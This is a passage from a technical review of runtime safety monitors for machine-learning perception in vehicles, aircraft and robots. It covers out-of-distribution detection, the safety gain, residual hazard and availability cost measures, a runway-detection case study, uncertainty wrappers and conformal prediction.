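If a network classifies an unusual image correctly, a monitor that rejects the image discards a correct answer. If the network gets an ordinary image wrong, a monitor that looks only for unusual images will miss the error. To see how much this matters, the team simulated a perfect out-of-distribution monitor. They ran 54 tests on different networks and different mixtures of ordinary and unusual images. Since they knew which images were unusual, they could have the simulated monitor reject exactly those.

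In some tests, the unusual images showed kinds of object that the network had never learned, so all its answers about them were wrong and the monitor correctly rejected them all. In most cases the monitor still missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, because the missed errors were on ordinary images. It did worse when the unusual images were altered photographs.

These percentages depend heavily on how many novel images a test contains. Suppose a network gets 94 per cent of 10,000 familiar images right and all of 10,000 novel images wrong. A perfect out-of-distribution monitor then misses 600 of 10,600 errors, or about 6 per cent. If the test contains only 100 novel images, the monitor misses 600 of 700 errors, or about 86 per cent. A vehicle that spends most of its time in familiar conditions is closer to the second case.

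Guérin and colleagues also compared six published monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether they scored them on finding unusual (out-of-distribution) images or on finding errors. For example, a box monitor found the largest share of errors but was not the best at finding unusual images. Developers who choose a monitor by its out-of-distribution score may therefore miss the one that is best at finding errors.

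In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise many of the same methods for how they detect new kinds of input. They argue that a network's uncertainty is a poor sign of novelty, because an image can be familiar and still hard to classify, and that larger models and more data do not solve this. Rejecting familiar but ambiguous images is a defect in a monitor meant to detect new kinds of input, but it may be correct behaviour in one meant to detect errors.

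Whether novelty predicts errors also varies between components. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines a network that plans a car's path and another that draws lane maps. Novelty in the lane-mapping network's internal features helped predict large errors, but novelty in the planner's camera features was a very weak predictor of whether the planned path would differ from an expert's. A monitor trained on labelled examples of such differences predicted them well from the planner's internal features. A monitor that used only the car's own motion and the planned path did even better, and adding the internal features did not clearly improve it. Engineers should therefore try the simple monitor first, since it is also easier to test.

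### Three measures

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) introduced three measures that score a monitor by its effect on errors. Dario and colleagues use a simplified form with n labelled test images. For image xᵢ, the network's answer is f(xᵢ) and the correct answer is yᵢ. The monitor's output m(xᵢ) is 1 if it rejects the image and 0 if it accepts it. A statement in square brackets equals 1 if true and 0 if false.

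- Safety gain = (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and m(xᵢ) = 1]
- Residual hazard = (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and m(xᵢ) = 0]
- Availability cost = (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and m(xᵢ) = 1]

Safety gain is the share of all images that the model gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share that the model gets wrong but the monitor accepts, and availability cost is the share that the model gets right but the monitor rejects.

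Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the network's own error rate, whichever monitor is in use. The three measures also give the error rate among the images that the monitor accepts:

residual hazard / (1 − safety gain − availability cost).

This rate matters to the software downstream, because it receives only the accepted images.

### The runway-detection study

Dario and colleagues used these measures to compare all three kinds of monitor on the task of finding the runway in an image taken during landing. Their images came from LARD, a public collection made largely with Google Earth Studio. The operational design domain covered clear daylight approaches to a marked, fully visible runway. The aircraft had to be within a cone extending from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway, with a descent angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side. Its bank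 could not exceed 10 degrees in either direction.

Of the 12,212 training images, 7,868 met the limits on position and attitude. The team discarded the rest and used 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. Splitting the images by runway kept near-copies of training images out of the validation set. The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small, fast network that draws a box around each object it finds.

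The design domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the cone. It could not check the weather, which LARD does not record. The out-of-distribution monitor calculated each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejected the image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training images. The out-of-model-scope monitor used box abstraction on numbers from the detector's last layer, with boxes built only from correct detections.

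The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the detector had never seen. The team counted the detector as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or drew a box in the wrong place. The placement test was strict, requiring the area shared by the drawn box and the true box to be at least 70 per cent of the area the two covered together. With no monitor, the residual hazard was 0.202, so the detector was wrong on about one image in five.

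The team also reports that the detector found 78.1 per cent of the runways. Each test image contains exactly one runway, so this implies errors on at least 21.9 per cent of images, slightly more than the 20.2 per cent on which the other results are based. This difference is too small to affect the broad comparison.

The table converts the results to 1,000 images. The last column follows from the other three.

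| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Landing cone (design domain) | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Image statistics (out-of-distribution) | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Feature boxes (out-of-model-scope) | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| Cone and statistics | 74 | 127 | 275 | 19.5% |
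| Cone and boxes | 74 | 127 | 203 | 17.6% |
| Statistics and boxes | 71 | 131 | 202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, the residual hazard falls from 0.202 to 0.105, as they catch 97 errors and miss 105. But they also reject 311 good images. The error rate among the 592 images they accept is 17.7 per cent, compared with 20.2 per cent with no monitor, so the software that receives those images is barely better off. The feature boxes alone bring the error rate down to 18.1 per cent while rejecting only 66 good images.

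The three monitors' combined safety gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains, and Dario and colleagues therefore emphasise that the monitors complement each other. Some of this effect would occur with any monitors that rejected different images. Together, the three monitors rejected 408 of 1,000 images and caught 97 errors, while rejecting 408 images at random would catch about 82.

In the same comparison, only the feature boxes clearly did better than random rejection. For every 1,000 images, the image statistics rejected 191 and caught 41 errors, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught 39. The landing cone caught 46 errors, against 41 for random rejection. With only 2,212 test images, differences this small could be due to chance. The feature boxes caught 40 errors, nearly twice the 21 expected from random rejection. Adding the image statistics to the cone and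 the boxes led to 131 more rejections. About 18 per cent of these were errors, the same as the error rate among all the images that the cone and the boxes had accepted.

In 2021, Ferreira and colleagues tested an autoencoder, a box monitor and a confidence monitor on 79 sets of images and found them no more accurate overall than a monitor that rejects images at random. On ordinary images, adding any of the three made the whole system less accurate than the classifier alone. The study used a small, old classifier, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current networks, but random rejection remains a useful baseline for any monitor.

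### What each measure hides

Safety gain does not count the good images that a monitor rejects, so a monitor that rejected every image would get the highest possible score. The possible gain is also larger when the detector is worse, so a monitor on a poor detector can score higher than a better monitor on a good detector.

Residual hazard can be just as misleading, since a monitor that rejects everything reduces it to zero. The measure also gives every error the same weight. In the runway study, a box that falls just short of the 70 per cent overlap threshold counts the same as a runway the detector missed, although a slightly misplaced box may do much less harm.

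Availability cost counts every rejected good answer as a loss, even when the system was not supposed to be operating. The test set included images from outside the landing cone. If the detector found the runway in one of these images and the cone monitor rejected the answer, the study counted a loss, although the monitor had followed its rules. Part of the cone monitor's availability cost of 0.159 therefore comes from the limits of the design domain. Testers could separate out this part by recalculating the measures using only the images inside the cone.

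The error rate among accepted images does not reflect how many images the monitor accepts. A monitor that accepted only ten of 1,000 images, all correct, would have an error rate of zero but be useless for landing.

None of these figures shows when the errors occur. Forty rejected images spread over an approach may have little effect if the aircraft can rely on the previous image for a moment, but forty in a row could force it to abandon the landing. The study treats images as independent, so its results cannot distinguish these cases.

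### Why corrupted images change the ranking

The team's second experiment altered all 2,212 test images by adding brightness, fog, random noise or one of two kinds of blur. Each alteration had three levels, making 15 corruptions in total. The experiment did not use the cone monitor, because the alterations changed only the images, not the recorded position and attitude. Fog is outside the design domain, but a monitor that checks only position cannot detect it.

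Now the image statistics looked far better than the feature boxes. With the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 816 of 1,000 images. The image statistics caught all of these errors, and the feature boxes caught 47.

The image statistics achieved this by rejecting every image. They did the same for five of the 15 corruptions, including the strongest brightness and the two stronger levels of one blur. Rejecting so many images is sensible under strong noise, when most of the detector's answers are wrong, but more wasteful in medium fog, when the detector was still right on 739 images in 1,000. The image statistics rejected 587 of those, along with 199 of the 261 errors. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 205 errors, so the monitor was good at recognising fog but did not help find the images the detector got wrong.

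Even corruption does not always show up in image statistics. At the middle level of frosted-glass blur, the detector was wrong on 386 images in 1,000. The image statistics caught only 60 of these errors, and the feature boxes caught 62.

The feature boxes had a different weakness, in that they caught fewer errors under medium noise than random rejection would have. The detector was wrong on 600 of 1,000 images. The boxes rejected 183 images, of which only 37 were errors, while rejecting 183 at random would have caught about 110. Dario and colleagues explain that a monitor that reads a network's internal features is affected by the same disturbances as the network. The monitor's design suggests another reason, because it takes its numbers from the bounding boxes that the detector draws. If noise makes the detector miss the runway and draw nothing, the monitor may have nothing to check.

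Which monitor is better therefore depends on how often corrupted images occur in service. In a mix of ordinary images and images with the strongest noise, the feature boxes give a lower error rate among accepted images until about one image in 40 is noisy, by the study's figures. Above that share, the image statistics do better. A test set with equal numbers of clean and corrupted images would hide this, because hardly any camera encounters that mix in service.

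Dario and colleagues recommend running the image statistics first, to remove clearly abnormal images, and then the feature boxes. On ordinary images, this pair gives almost the same error rate as the boxes alone but rejects 136 more good images in every 1,000. In return, it protects against heavy corruption, so designers need to know how often such corruption happens to decide whether the extra rejections are justified. They conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use with any of the monitors.

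### Scoring the whole system

The original definitions by Guerin and colleagues are broader than the image counts. They score each answer on the safety of everything that happens afterwards. Safety gain is how much the monitor raises this score on average. Availability cost is how much the monitor lowers, on average, a similar score for mission progress. These scores can rarely be calculated exactly, but a simulator can estimate them.

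The team did this for a simulated car with a pedestrian detector. In 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while the software added faults to the camera images. The monitor stopped the car if the contrast fell too low or if an object suddenly appeared in front of it. Image by image, the monitor caught about three-quarters of the detector's errors, with an availability cost of only 0.065. But about eight of the runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor, and it prevented only half of those. It also reduced the car's driving time by 80 per cent.

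The two results differ so much because a single alarm ended a run. If each image has a 6.5 per cent chance of causing a false alarm, and the images are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 images is 74 per cent. Alarms on successive images are not independent, but a small false-alarm rate per image can still end most runs.

Rejecting a good answer may also be dangerous. In the same paper, a monitor for drones making emergency landings had a safety gain of 0.805 when the team counted the unsafe landing sites the monitor rejected. The gain was only 0.108 when the team compared the sites where the drone would have landed, because the monitor sometimes rejected a good site when there was no other.

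*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) took a smaller step towards evaluating the whole system by separating hazardous errors from harmless ones. It counted an error as hazardous if the detector missed a car in the region directly ahead. The monitors predicted errors from conditions such as weather, time of day and contrast. In the published results, the proposed monitor, which uses human-readable rules, caught none of the hazardous errors, although the paper says it increased safety more than the other monitors did. A neural network monitor caught most of the hazardous errors but unnecessarily rejected 77 per cent of all images.

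These results are too weak to rank the monitors. Only about a dozen images, or roughly half a per cent, contained hazardous errors. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but in the results for all missed objects the total ranges from 0.396 to 0.475. The benchmark counts single images, but according to the paper, the car would crash only after the detector had missed the vehicle ahead in 14 images in a row.

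In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) scored monitors by the total penalty incurred in completing a task. The monitors watched learned components that turn camera images and written instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. After an alarm, the robot stopped, returned to the start and tried again. Each reset added 1 to the penalty, and a typical successful attempt added 0.1.

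One monitor raised an alarm when the robot arm stopped making progress. In one set of tests, it caught 88 per cent of failures, on average at step 133 of 220. Catching a failure therefore saved an average of 87 steps, a benefit of about 0.09 units. Each false alarm caused a loss of about 1.24 units, because the robot had to reset and repeat a task it would have completed. One false alarm therefore cancelled out the benefit of about 14 caught failures.

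The team derived a formula for the highest false-alarm rate at which a monitor pays for itself:

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d c (T − t) / (Δ + C).

The share of attempts that fail is p = 0.137, and the monitor catches a share d = 0.879 of them. Each caught failure saves T − t steps at a cost of c per step, so c(T − t) = 0.09. A false alarm adds Δ = 0.94, which is the cost of a reset minus the cost of the steps saved by cutting short a good attempt. The average cost of completing the task with no monitor is C = 0.30. With these values, the monitor reduces the average cost only if it raises false alarms on fewer than about 1 per cent of successful attempts. Its actual false-alarm rate was 7.25 per cent, although the team had tuned it for 5 per cent. Even for a detector that recognised every failure at the first step, the limit would be only 2 to 3.3 per cent.

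Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared five monitors in up to four sets of tests each, 15 combinations in all. Five common measures of detection and timing gave 75 verdicts, 61 of which favoured the monitor. On the cost of completing the task, using a monitor was not clearly better than never intervening in any of the 15 combinations. Having the robot make a short recovery movement instead of a full reset made the alarms much less costly, but they were still not clearly worthwhile on the two main sets of tests.

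The detection scores were partly an artefact of the test. Every failure in the experiment was a time-out at 220 steps, so a program that counted steps could separate failures from successes perfectly. The results on whether the monitor is worth using also reflect a mild setting, in which a failed attempt wastes time but breaks nothing. If every failure left to run also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and every correct alarm prevented that damage, the formula's limit on false alarms would be about 11 per cent of successful attempts, and the same monitor, with its rate of 7.25 per cent, would be worth using.

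## Testing monitors that are themselves learned

Many perception monitors, including autoencoders and box monitors, are learned from data like the networks they monitor, so engineers have a second component that they cannot verify. The monitor's task may be simpler than the network's, since it is easier to recognise that an image is hazy than to read the road sign in it. But test data for the monitor are harder to find, because it is most needed on inputs that nobody has collected.

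### Test data for the unfamiliar

The National Academies report recommends giving every learned component its own novelty detector, a monitor that raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar for the component to process reliably. The self-driving car in the report's example has eight vision components, so it would need eight novelty detectors, each with its own tests.

Data collected for these tests often stops being novel. Suppose a car's object detector was trained without images of street sweepers. Once engineers have enough photographs of sweepers to test the novelty detector, they will usually want to train the object detector on them, because a car that recognises sweepers is safer than one that only flags them as unfamiliar. After that training, sweepers are no longer novel, and the engineers need another unfamiliar object for the test.

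The report proposes that engineers list the ways the surroundings are likely to vary, such as the height, width, colour and speed of other vehicles, and collect or synthesise examples of each. They then train the novelty detector on some of these novelties and measure its errors on the rest. By repeating this with more novelties in the training set, they can plot a learning curve and extend it to estimate the detector's eventual error rate.

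For example, a detector might miss 20 per cent of the held-out novelties after training on 10 kinds, 14 per cent after 20 kinds and 10 per cent after 40. If that trend continued, reaching 1 per cent would take about 4,000 kinds, which is probably more than anyone could think of. The number of held-out kinds matters too. If the detector caught all of 30 held-out kinds, the engineers could be 95 per cent confident only that its true miss rate was no higher than just under 10 per cent, however many photographs of each kind they took.

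A monitor can also learn the limits of the operational design domain instead of following written rules. To train this operational domain detector, engineers try to "surround" the domain with examples of every way the system could leave it. For a landing system limited to clear daylight, these might include dusk, fog, snow and grass airstrips. They then choose a threshold that catches essentially all departures without too many false alarms. The report describes this detector as easier to evaluate than a novelty detector, because its designers wrote the limits of the domain and so know at least some of the conditions outside them.

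The verification data should come from a separate team that writes its own data requirements. Builders who forgot about low sun would leave it out of both the training and test sets, but another team might remember it. The report also suggests having several teams write requirements independently and treating close agreement as a good sign. Agreement is weaker evidence if the teams have similar experience, since they may all forget the same thing.

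Even after a careful test of this kind, the validity of novelty and domain detectors rests on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment, as the report states in its Finding 3-7. One assumption is that the training data vary in every important way that future inputs will. A network learns to represent only what its task requires. If it tells cars from lorries by their outlines, it may have no internal feature for flames, and a monitor that relies on its features may classify a burning car as ordinary.

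*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes a method that calculates a system's operating conditions from recorded data. In one example, the data cover encounters between aircraft in which the other aircraft never climbed or descended, so the calculation leaves out its vertical speed. Unless designers add a separate rule, the resulting conditions cannot distinguish an aircraft in level flight from one that is climbing.

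### Training a monitor on degraded images

Poor-quality inputs can be rare in a representative sample and difficult to collect, as *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018) points out. Engineers can instead create them by degrading good images. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues used this approach to train a monitor in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024).

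The learned component was a network that read German speed-limit signs with 98 per cent accuracy. The team added haze and blur to 4,110 images, using five levels of each, including none. To add haze, they changed each pixel x to

(1 − ε)x + εC,

where C is the colour of the haze and ε is its strength, from 0 for a clear image to 1 for nothing but haze. To add blur, they replaced each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. They looked at the results and reduced the strongest levels to keep the images realistic. The 25 combinations gave 102,750 images.

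The team then ran the sign reader on each of the 25 sets. It was at least 70 per cent accurate on 15 sets, which they labelled as safe for normal driving. It was between 40 and 70 per cent accurate on seven sets, which they labelled as needing a lower top speed. On the remaining three it was below 40 per cent accurate, and the car would have to stop or hand over to a person. A second network, the monitor, learned to assign these labels to single images. It chose the right label for 92 per cent of the test images.

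A program that always answered "normal driving" would have scored 60 per cent, so the monitor clearly learned something. But the test was easy, because the team shuffled the images before putting 80 per cent in the training set and 20 per cent in the test set. On average, 20 of the 25 versions of each photograph went into training and five into testing. The test therefore showed that the monitor could recognise familiar levels of haze and blur on familiar photographs, but not how it would respond to snow, a cracked lens or even an intermediate level of haze. A harder test would keep all versions of some photographs out of training, along with at least one kind of damage.

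Another weakness of the labels is that each describes a whole set of images rather than a single image. A set on which the sign reader was 71 per cent accurate counts as safe for normal driving, so even a perfect monitor would let the car carry on while the network misread 29 signs in 100. The thresholds were illustrative, and a real project would take them from its safety analysis. Vardal and colleagues note that changing the thresholds would change the numbers of missed dangers and false warnings, and that people might switch off a monitor that gave too many false warnings. They also acknowledge that real haze is uneven and that their method needs more realistic tests.

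Later work has tested monitors on damaged or altered inputs in other tasks. In the runway study by Dario and colleagues, the monitor based on image statistics caught nearly all errors in the thickest fog. In the thinnest fog, it rejected 400 of 1,000 images and caught 89 of the 242 errors, fewer than the roughly 97 that rejecting 400 at random would have caught. Mild damage can therefore be a harder test than severe damage, at least for a monitor that flags extreme images.

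*Lost in Fog* (2026) examines driving models that produce both a planned path and a written explanation. An experimental monitor compared the model's explanations for a clean image and a damaged copy, and treated a change as a sign that the path had gone wrong. Under severe noise it caught 63.3 per cent of the failures and raised false alarms in 27.1 per cent of the other cases. It missed failures because the model kept writing fluent explanations while its path was failing. More than 79 per cent of alarms were correct, but these rates imply that more than 60 per cent of the test cases were failures. Failures would be much rarer in ordinary driving, so false alarms could make up a larger share of all alarms. The monitor also could not work on the road, where there is no clean copy of the image. The paper suggests using the paired images to train a monitor that needs only the damaged one,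 which is close to the York and Oxford method.

*SEVI* (2026) tests a safety critic, a network that predicts whether a robot's actions are safe, with unfamiliar objects, rearranged cables and new camera positions. It reports that these changes caused a large shift in the network's internal features, which shows that the test was demanding but not that the robot will encounter the same changes in service.

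According to *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a deployment test of such a monitor should use new starting positions and random seeds, set the alarm threshold on separate clean data, and measure misses, false alarms and how much usable warning the monitor gives. The study measured only how well the monitor's scores ranked cases after the event. Tests against malicious inputs must cover the learned component and its monitor together, since an attacker may look for an input that fools both.

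### Wrappers that promise an error rate

A statistical wrapper outputs a number instead of a label such as "slow down". One kind, the uncertainty wrapper, treats the learned component as a black box and estimates the probability that its current answer is wrong. The Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Germany introduced it in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019).

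The wrapper uses information about input quality, such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens. A decision tree, which is a series of simple questions, groups situations with similar error rates. Experts can read the questions and judge whether they make sense. Engineers then run labelled calibration data through the tree, count the errors in each group and calculate an upper limit on the group's error rate. These data must represent the intended use and be separate from the data used to build the tree (*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, 2022). In operation, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current situation and reports that group's upper limit.

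The limit depends on how much data the group contains. Suppose a group has 200 calibration images and the learned component gets all of them right. As with failure-free flight hours, a perfect record gives only an upper limit on the group's error rate. If the images are independent, that limit is 3.4 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence (0.966²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001).

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested a wrapper on a network that reads traffic signs as a car approaches them. They added nine kinds of damage to the images, including rain, glare and a steamed-up lens, and used German weather records and street locations to make the mixture realistic. The network misread 7.89 per cent of the images. Taking a majority vote over successive images of the same sign reduced the error rate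 to 5.57 per cent.

The wrapper then took into account how the answers had developed during the approach, for example how many earlier answers agreed with the vote. In 65.9 per cent of cases, it gave an upper bound of 0.72 per cent on the error rate, with 99.9 per cent confidence. A car could rely on the sign reader in those cases and drive more cautiously in the rest.

The team also tried simpler ways to combine the uncertainties of successive images. If two images each have a 10 per cent chance of error, multiplying the two gives 1 per cent, but this assumes that the errors are independent, and dirt on the lens spoils both images. Multiplying made the wrapper badly overconfident. Using the highest uncertainty in the series made it so cautious that a system relying on it might be unusable.

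Dependence between images also weakens the 0.72 per cent guarantee. The calibration data came from 392 approaches to a sign. The team reused each approach 28 times under different conditions and took ten images each time. The standard calculation treats all 109,760 images as independent. If each approach counted only once, even 392 approaches without an error would support an error limit no lower than 1.7 per cent. Varying the conditions adds some information, so the evidence amounts to more than 392 independent trials but probably far fewer than 109,760.

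An uncertainty wrapper should also check whether the system is operating in the conditions its designers intended, for example by comparing its GPS position with the borders of Germany if it was designed for use there. Groß and colleagues left out this check and used only data from within the intended conditions, so their result does not apply to a car outside those conditions.

Even if the 0.72 per cent figure is right, it allows one misread sign in 139. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, committee chair Pappas notes that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 per cent accuracy, while safety-critical systems call for error rates of about one in a billion. Uncertainty wrappers may be more useful where a person can examine doubtful results. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applies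 one to flow cytometry, a laboratory method for analysing cells, to help users decide how to use each result.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction widens a model's answer until it contains the true one with a chosen probability. A classifier gives a set of possible labels instead of one, and a network that estimates a quantity gives a range. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) shows that the method works with any trained model, however poor.

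Suppose a network estimates the gap between two drones, and engineers want a range that contains the true gap 90 per cent of the time. The permitted error rate, α, is then 0.1. They take n = 19 new images for which they know the true gap, record the size of the network's error on each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. The method picks the error in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18,

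where the brackets mean "round up". If the 18th smallest error is 3.1 m, the wrapper adds and subtracts 3.1 m from every new estimate. An estimate of 70 m becomes a range from 66.9 to 73.1 m.

To see why this works, imagine adding the error on a new image to the sorted list. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. In 18 of them, it is no larger than 3.1 m. The chance that the range contains the true gap is therefore 18 in 20, or 90 per cent. In general,

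P(true value lies in the range) ≥ 1 − α.

The argument requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning every order of the 20 errors is equally likely. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this as a weaker condition than requiring independent data from a single source. Video can still violate the condition, because each frame resembles the one before it more than it resembles the calibration images.

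The 90 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With 19 images, about one set in 12 would give a range that contains the true gap less than 80 per cent of the time. With 1,000 images, the range typically contains the true gap between 88 and 92 per cent of the time. Engineers deploy a wrapper calibrated on one set, so *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee that applies to a single calibrated predictor.

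Stronger guarantees need much more data. A range that holds 99.9 per cent of the time requires at least 999 calibration images, and with exactly 999 the method uses the largest error. A failure rate of one in a billion would require almost a billion images. Conformal prediction therefore still needs the huge amount of testing that a monitor was meant to avoid. The 3.1 m figure also cannot serve as the sensor error limit in the drone proof, because the error must never exceed that limit.

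Conformal prediction's guarantee is also an average over situations. If 90 per cent of flights are in clear air and 10 per cent in mist, a method whose ranges contain the true value on every clear flight but never in mist still meets a 90 per cent target. Engineers can calibrate each situation separately, but they then need enough images of each. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) reports that a combination of the two methods adapted its sets of possible answers to the situation better than conformal prediction alone. The uncertainty wrapper was the most reliable at estimating the chance that a single answer is wrong.

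Another version of conformal prediction detects unusual inputs and needs only ordinary images for calibration, which avoids the paradox of having to collect novelties in advance. Engineers give each ordinary image a novelty score and set the threshold so that no more than a chosen share of ordinary images will cause alarms. This limits only false alarms, so a monitor that assigned scores at random would meet the limit but be useless at finding novelties. When Angelopoulos and Bates used the method to find abusive online comments, with false alarms limited to 10 per cent, it caught 70 per cent of them.

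### When conditions shift

Conformal prediction can lose its guarantee when operating conditions differ from those in the calibration data. Suppose mist doubles all the errors in the drone example. The range of 3.1 m either way then covers only errors that would have been below 1.55 m in clear air. If 12 of the 19 calibration errors were that small, the range contains the true gap only about 60 per cent of the time, but the wrapper still reports 90 per cent.

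Engineers can correct for some changes. For example, they can give dusk images less weight if half of the calibration images show dusk but only 5 per cent of flights take place then. This works if they know how the mixture has changed and if images of each kind are as hard to judge as before. Reweighting cannot help with a condition missing from the calibration set.

For gradual changes, engineers can give recent data more weight. Angelopoulos and Bates give a lower limit on how often the range will then be right:

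1 − α − 2 Σ w̃ᵢεᵢ.

Here w̃ᵢ is the share of the weight given to calibration image i, and εᵢ measures how much conditions have changed since that image was taken, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every εᵢ is 0.05, a 90 per cent guarantee falls to about 80 per cent. If every εᵢ is 0.45, it falls to about zero. Engineers never know these values exactly, so the formula explains how the guarantee weakens, but they cannot use it to calculate how much of the guarantee remains.

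A wrapper can also recalibrate during operation if the correct answers become available soon after each prediction. In one of Angelopoulos and Bates's examples, a temperature forecaster that used only recent errors recovered quickly after an abrupt change in the data. A self-driving car can recalibrate its predictions of where pedestrians will go in a similar way because, as the National Academies report notes, it can observe where they went a few seconds later. The car may never get such feedback when it misreads a speed-limit sign.

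Lin and Dutta (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, combined this kind of recalibration with continued training. Their monitor predicts the path of a race car and raises an alarm if the path would break a safety rule, such as by hitting an obstacle. The combination caught a high share of violations in good time, with less loss of precision. But a monitor that keeps learning gradually becomes different from the one the engineers tested, so they also have to test the updating process, including how it responds to wrong or misleading data.

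Field data can help engineers check assumptions that they could not check before deployment. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose running a learned component in shadow mode, in which the system records the component's outputs but does not act on them. They divide the operational design domain into situations and keep a separate record of successes and failures for each. Three yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, strong wind and darkness, give eight situations. If the system estimates a 70 per cent probability of rain, 70 per cent of each result goes to the records for situations with rain.

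Separate records matter because a single failure rate can hide a serious weakness. If a detector fails in 10 of 980 clear scenes and 10 of 20 rainy ones, its failure rate is 2 per cent overall but 50 per cent in rain. The method also calculates the uncertainty of each record as W/(r + W), where r is the number of results and W is usually 2 for a record of successes and failures. With W = 2, the uncertainty is 20 per cent after eight results and 0.2 per cent after 998, so engineers can see where they need more data. When Herd and colleagues applied the method to a detector of people and other road users, they found situations where it performed poorly and gaps in the data that a single failure rate had hidden. A person or another sensor must still judge whether each recorded answer was right.

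### Monitoring the monitor

A detector of unfamiliar inputs that works 99 per cent of the time can still leave serious hazards, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. The review therefore recommends redundant techniques for monitoring the monitors themselves. If the additional monitor is also learned, it may need a monitor of its own. If each monitor misses 10 per cent of the dangers, two together would miss 1 per cent and three would miss 0.1 per cent, but only if their misses are independent. That is unlikely if they share a camera or training data.

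One way to end this regress is to use a simple rule, such as one that compares a GPS position with a border. This rule needs no training, and engineers can verify its code and measure the sensor's errors by conventional methods. It also uses a different sensor, which fog does not affect. But the rule cannot detect what is on the runway. The National Academies report gives the example of a driver-assistance system designed for motorways in daylight and good weather. GPS can confirm that the car is on a motorway, but if the system uses computer vision to look for fog, that part of the check is learned and will make mistakes. A dedicated visibility sensor could do some of this work.

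Engineers can also build a monitor with a fixed calculation instead of random training. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* describes such a method, which produces the same monitor each time it is run on the same data. The result still depends on which data engineers put in, as the missing vertical speed showed.

If a monitor has to be learned, engineers may be able to verify it after training. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) treats a monitor as correct if it raises an alarm for every unsafe sequence of observations. The check uses a probabilistic model of a system whose state the sensors only partly reveal. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) deals with neural networks that serve as safety certificates, much like control barrier functions. The software checks the network during operation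 for the states the vehicle could reach next, instead of verifying it in advance for every possible state. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, this method detected violations with little extra computation.

With these checks, engineers rely on a model of the system instead of the training data. This helps if they can test the model directly, for example by measuring how fast a drone brakes. It helps less if the model must include how often a camera network mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, because that rate also comes from data. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* applies a similar principle to monitors written by an AI model. Engineers check each proposed monitor against the property it should enforce, so they don't have to trust the AI model that wrote it. They still have to show that the monitor's input signals correctly represent what is happening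 in the world.

Engineers can also accept that the monitor will make mistakes and limit what they claim. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) describes a shield for systems whose perception is sometimes wrong. The method uses labelled data to estimate a range for each error rate. For example, the chance of reporting a clear path when there is an obstacle might be between 2 and 6 per cent. The shield works out which states the system might be in and blocks any action whose chance of staying safe over a set number of steps could be too low.

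The guarantee holds with high probability if the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges. In four case studies, this shield and its variants made the system safer than existing methods did. Mist could still raise an error rate from 6 to 20 per cent and remove the guarantee without causing an alarm. But engineers know which error rates the guarantee depends on, so they can measure those rates in mist before allowing the system to operate there.

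## False alarms and unnecessary interventions

A monitor that raises a false alarm on 0.5 per cent of its checks may look accurate in a laboratory test. If it ran ten checks a second on a vehicle, or 36,000 an hour, it would raise 180 false alarms an hour. The vehicle would be unusable if each one triggered the brakes.

### Waiting for confirmation

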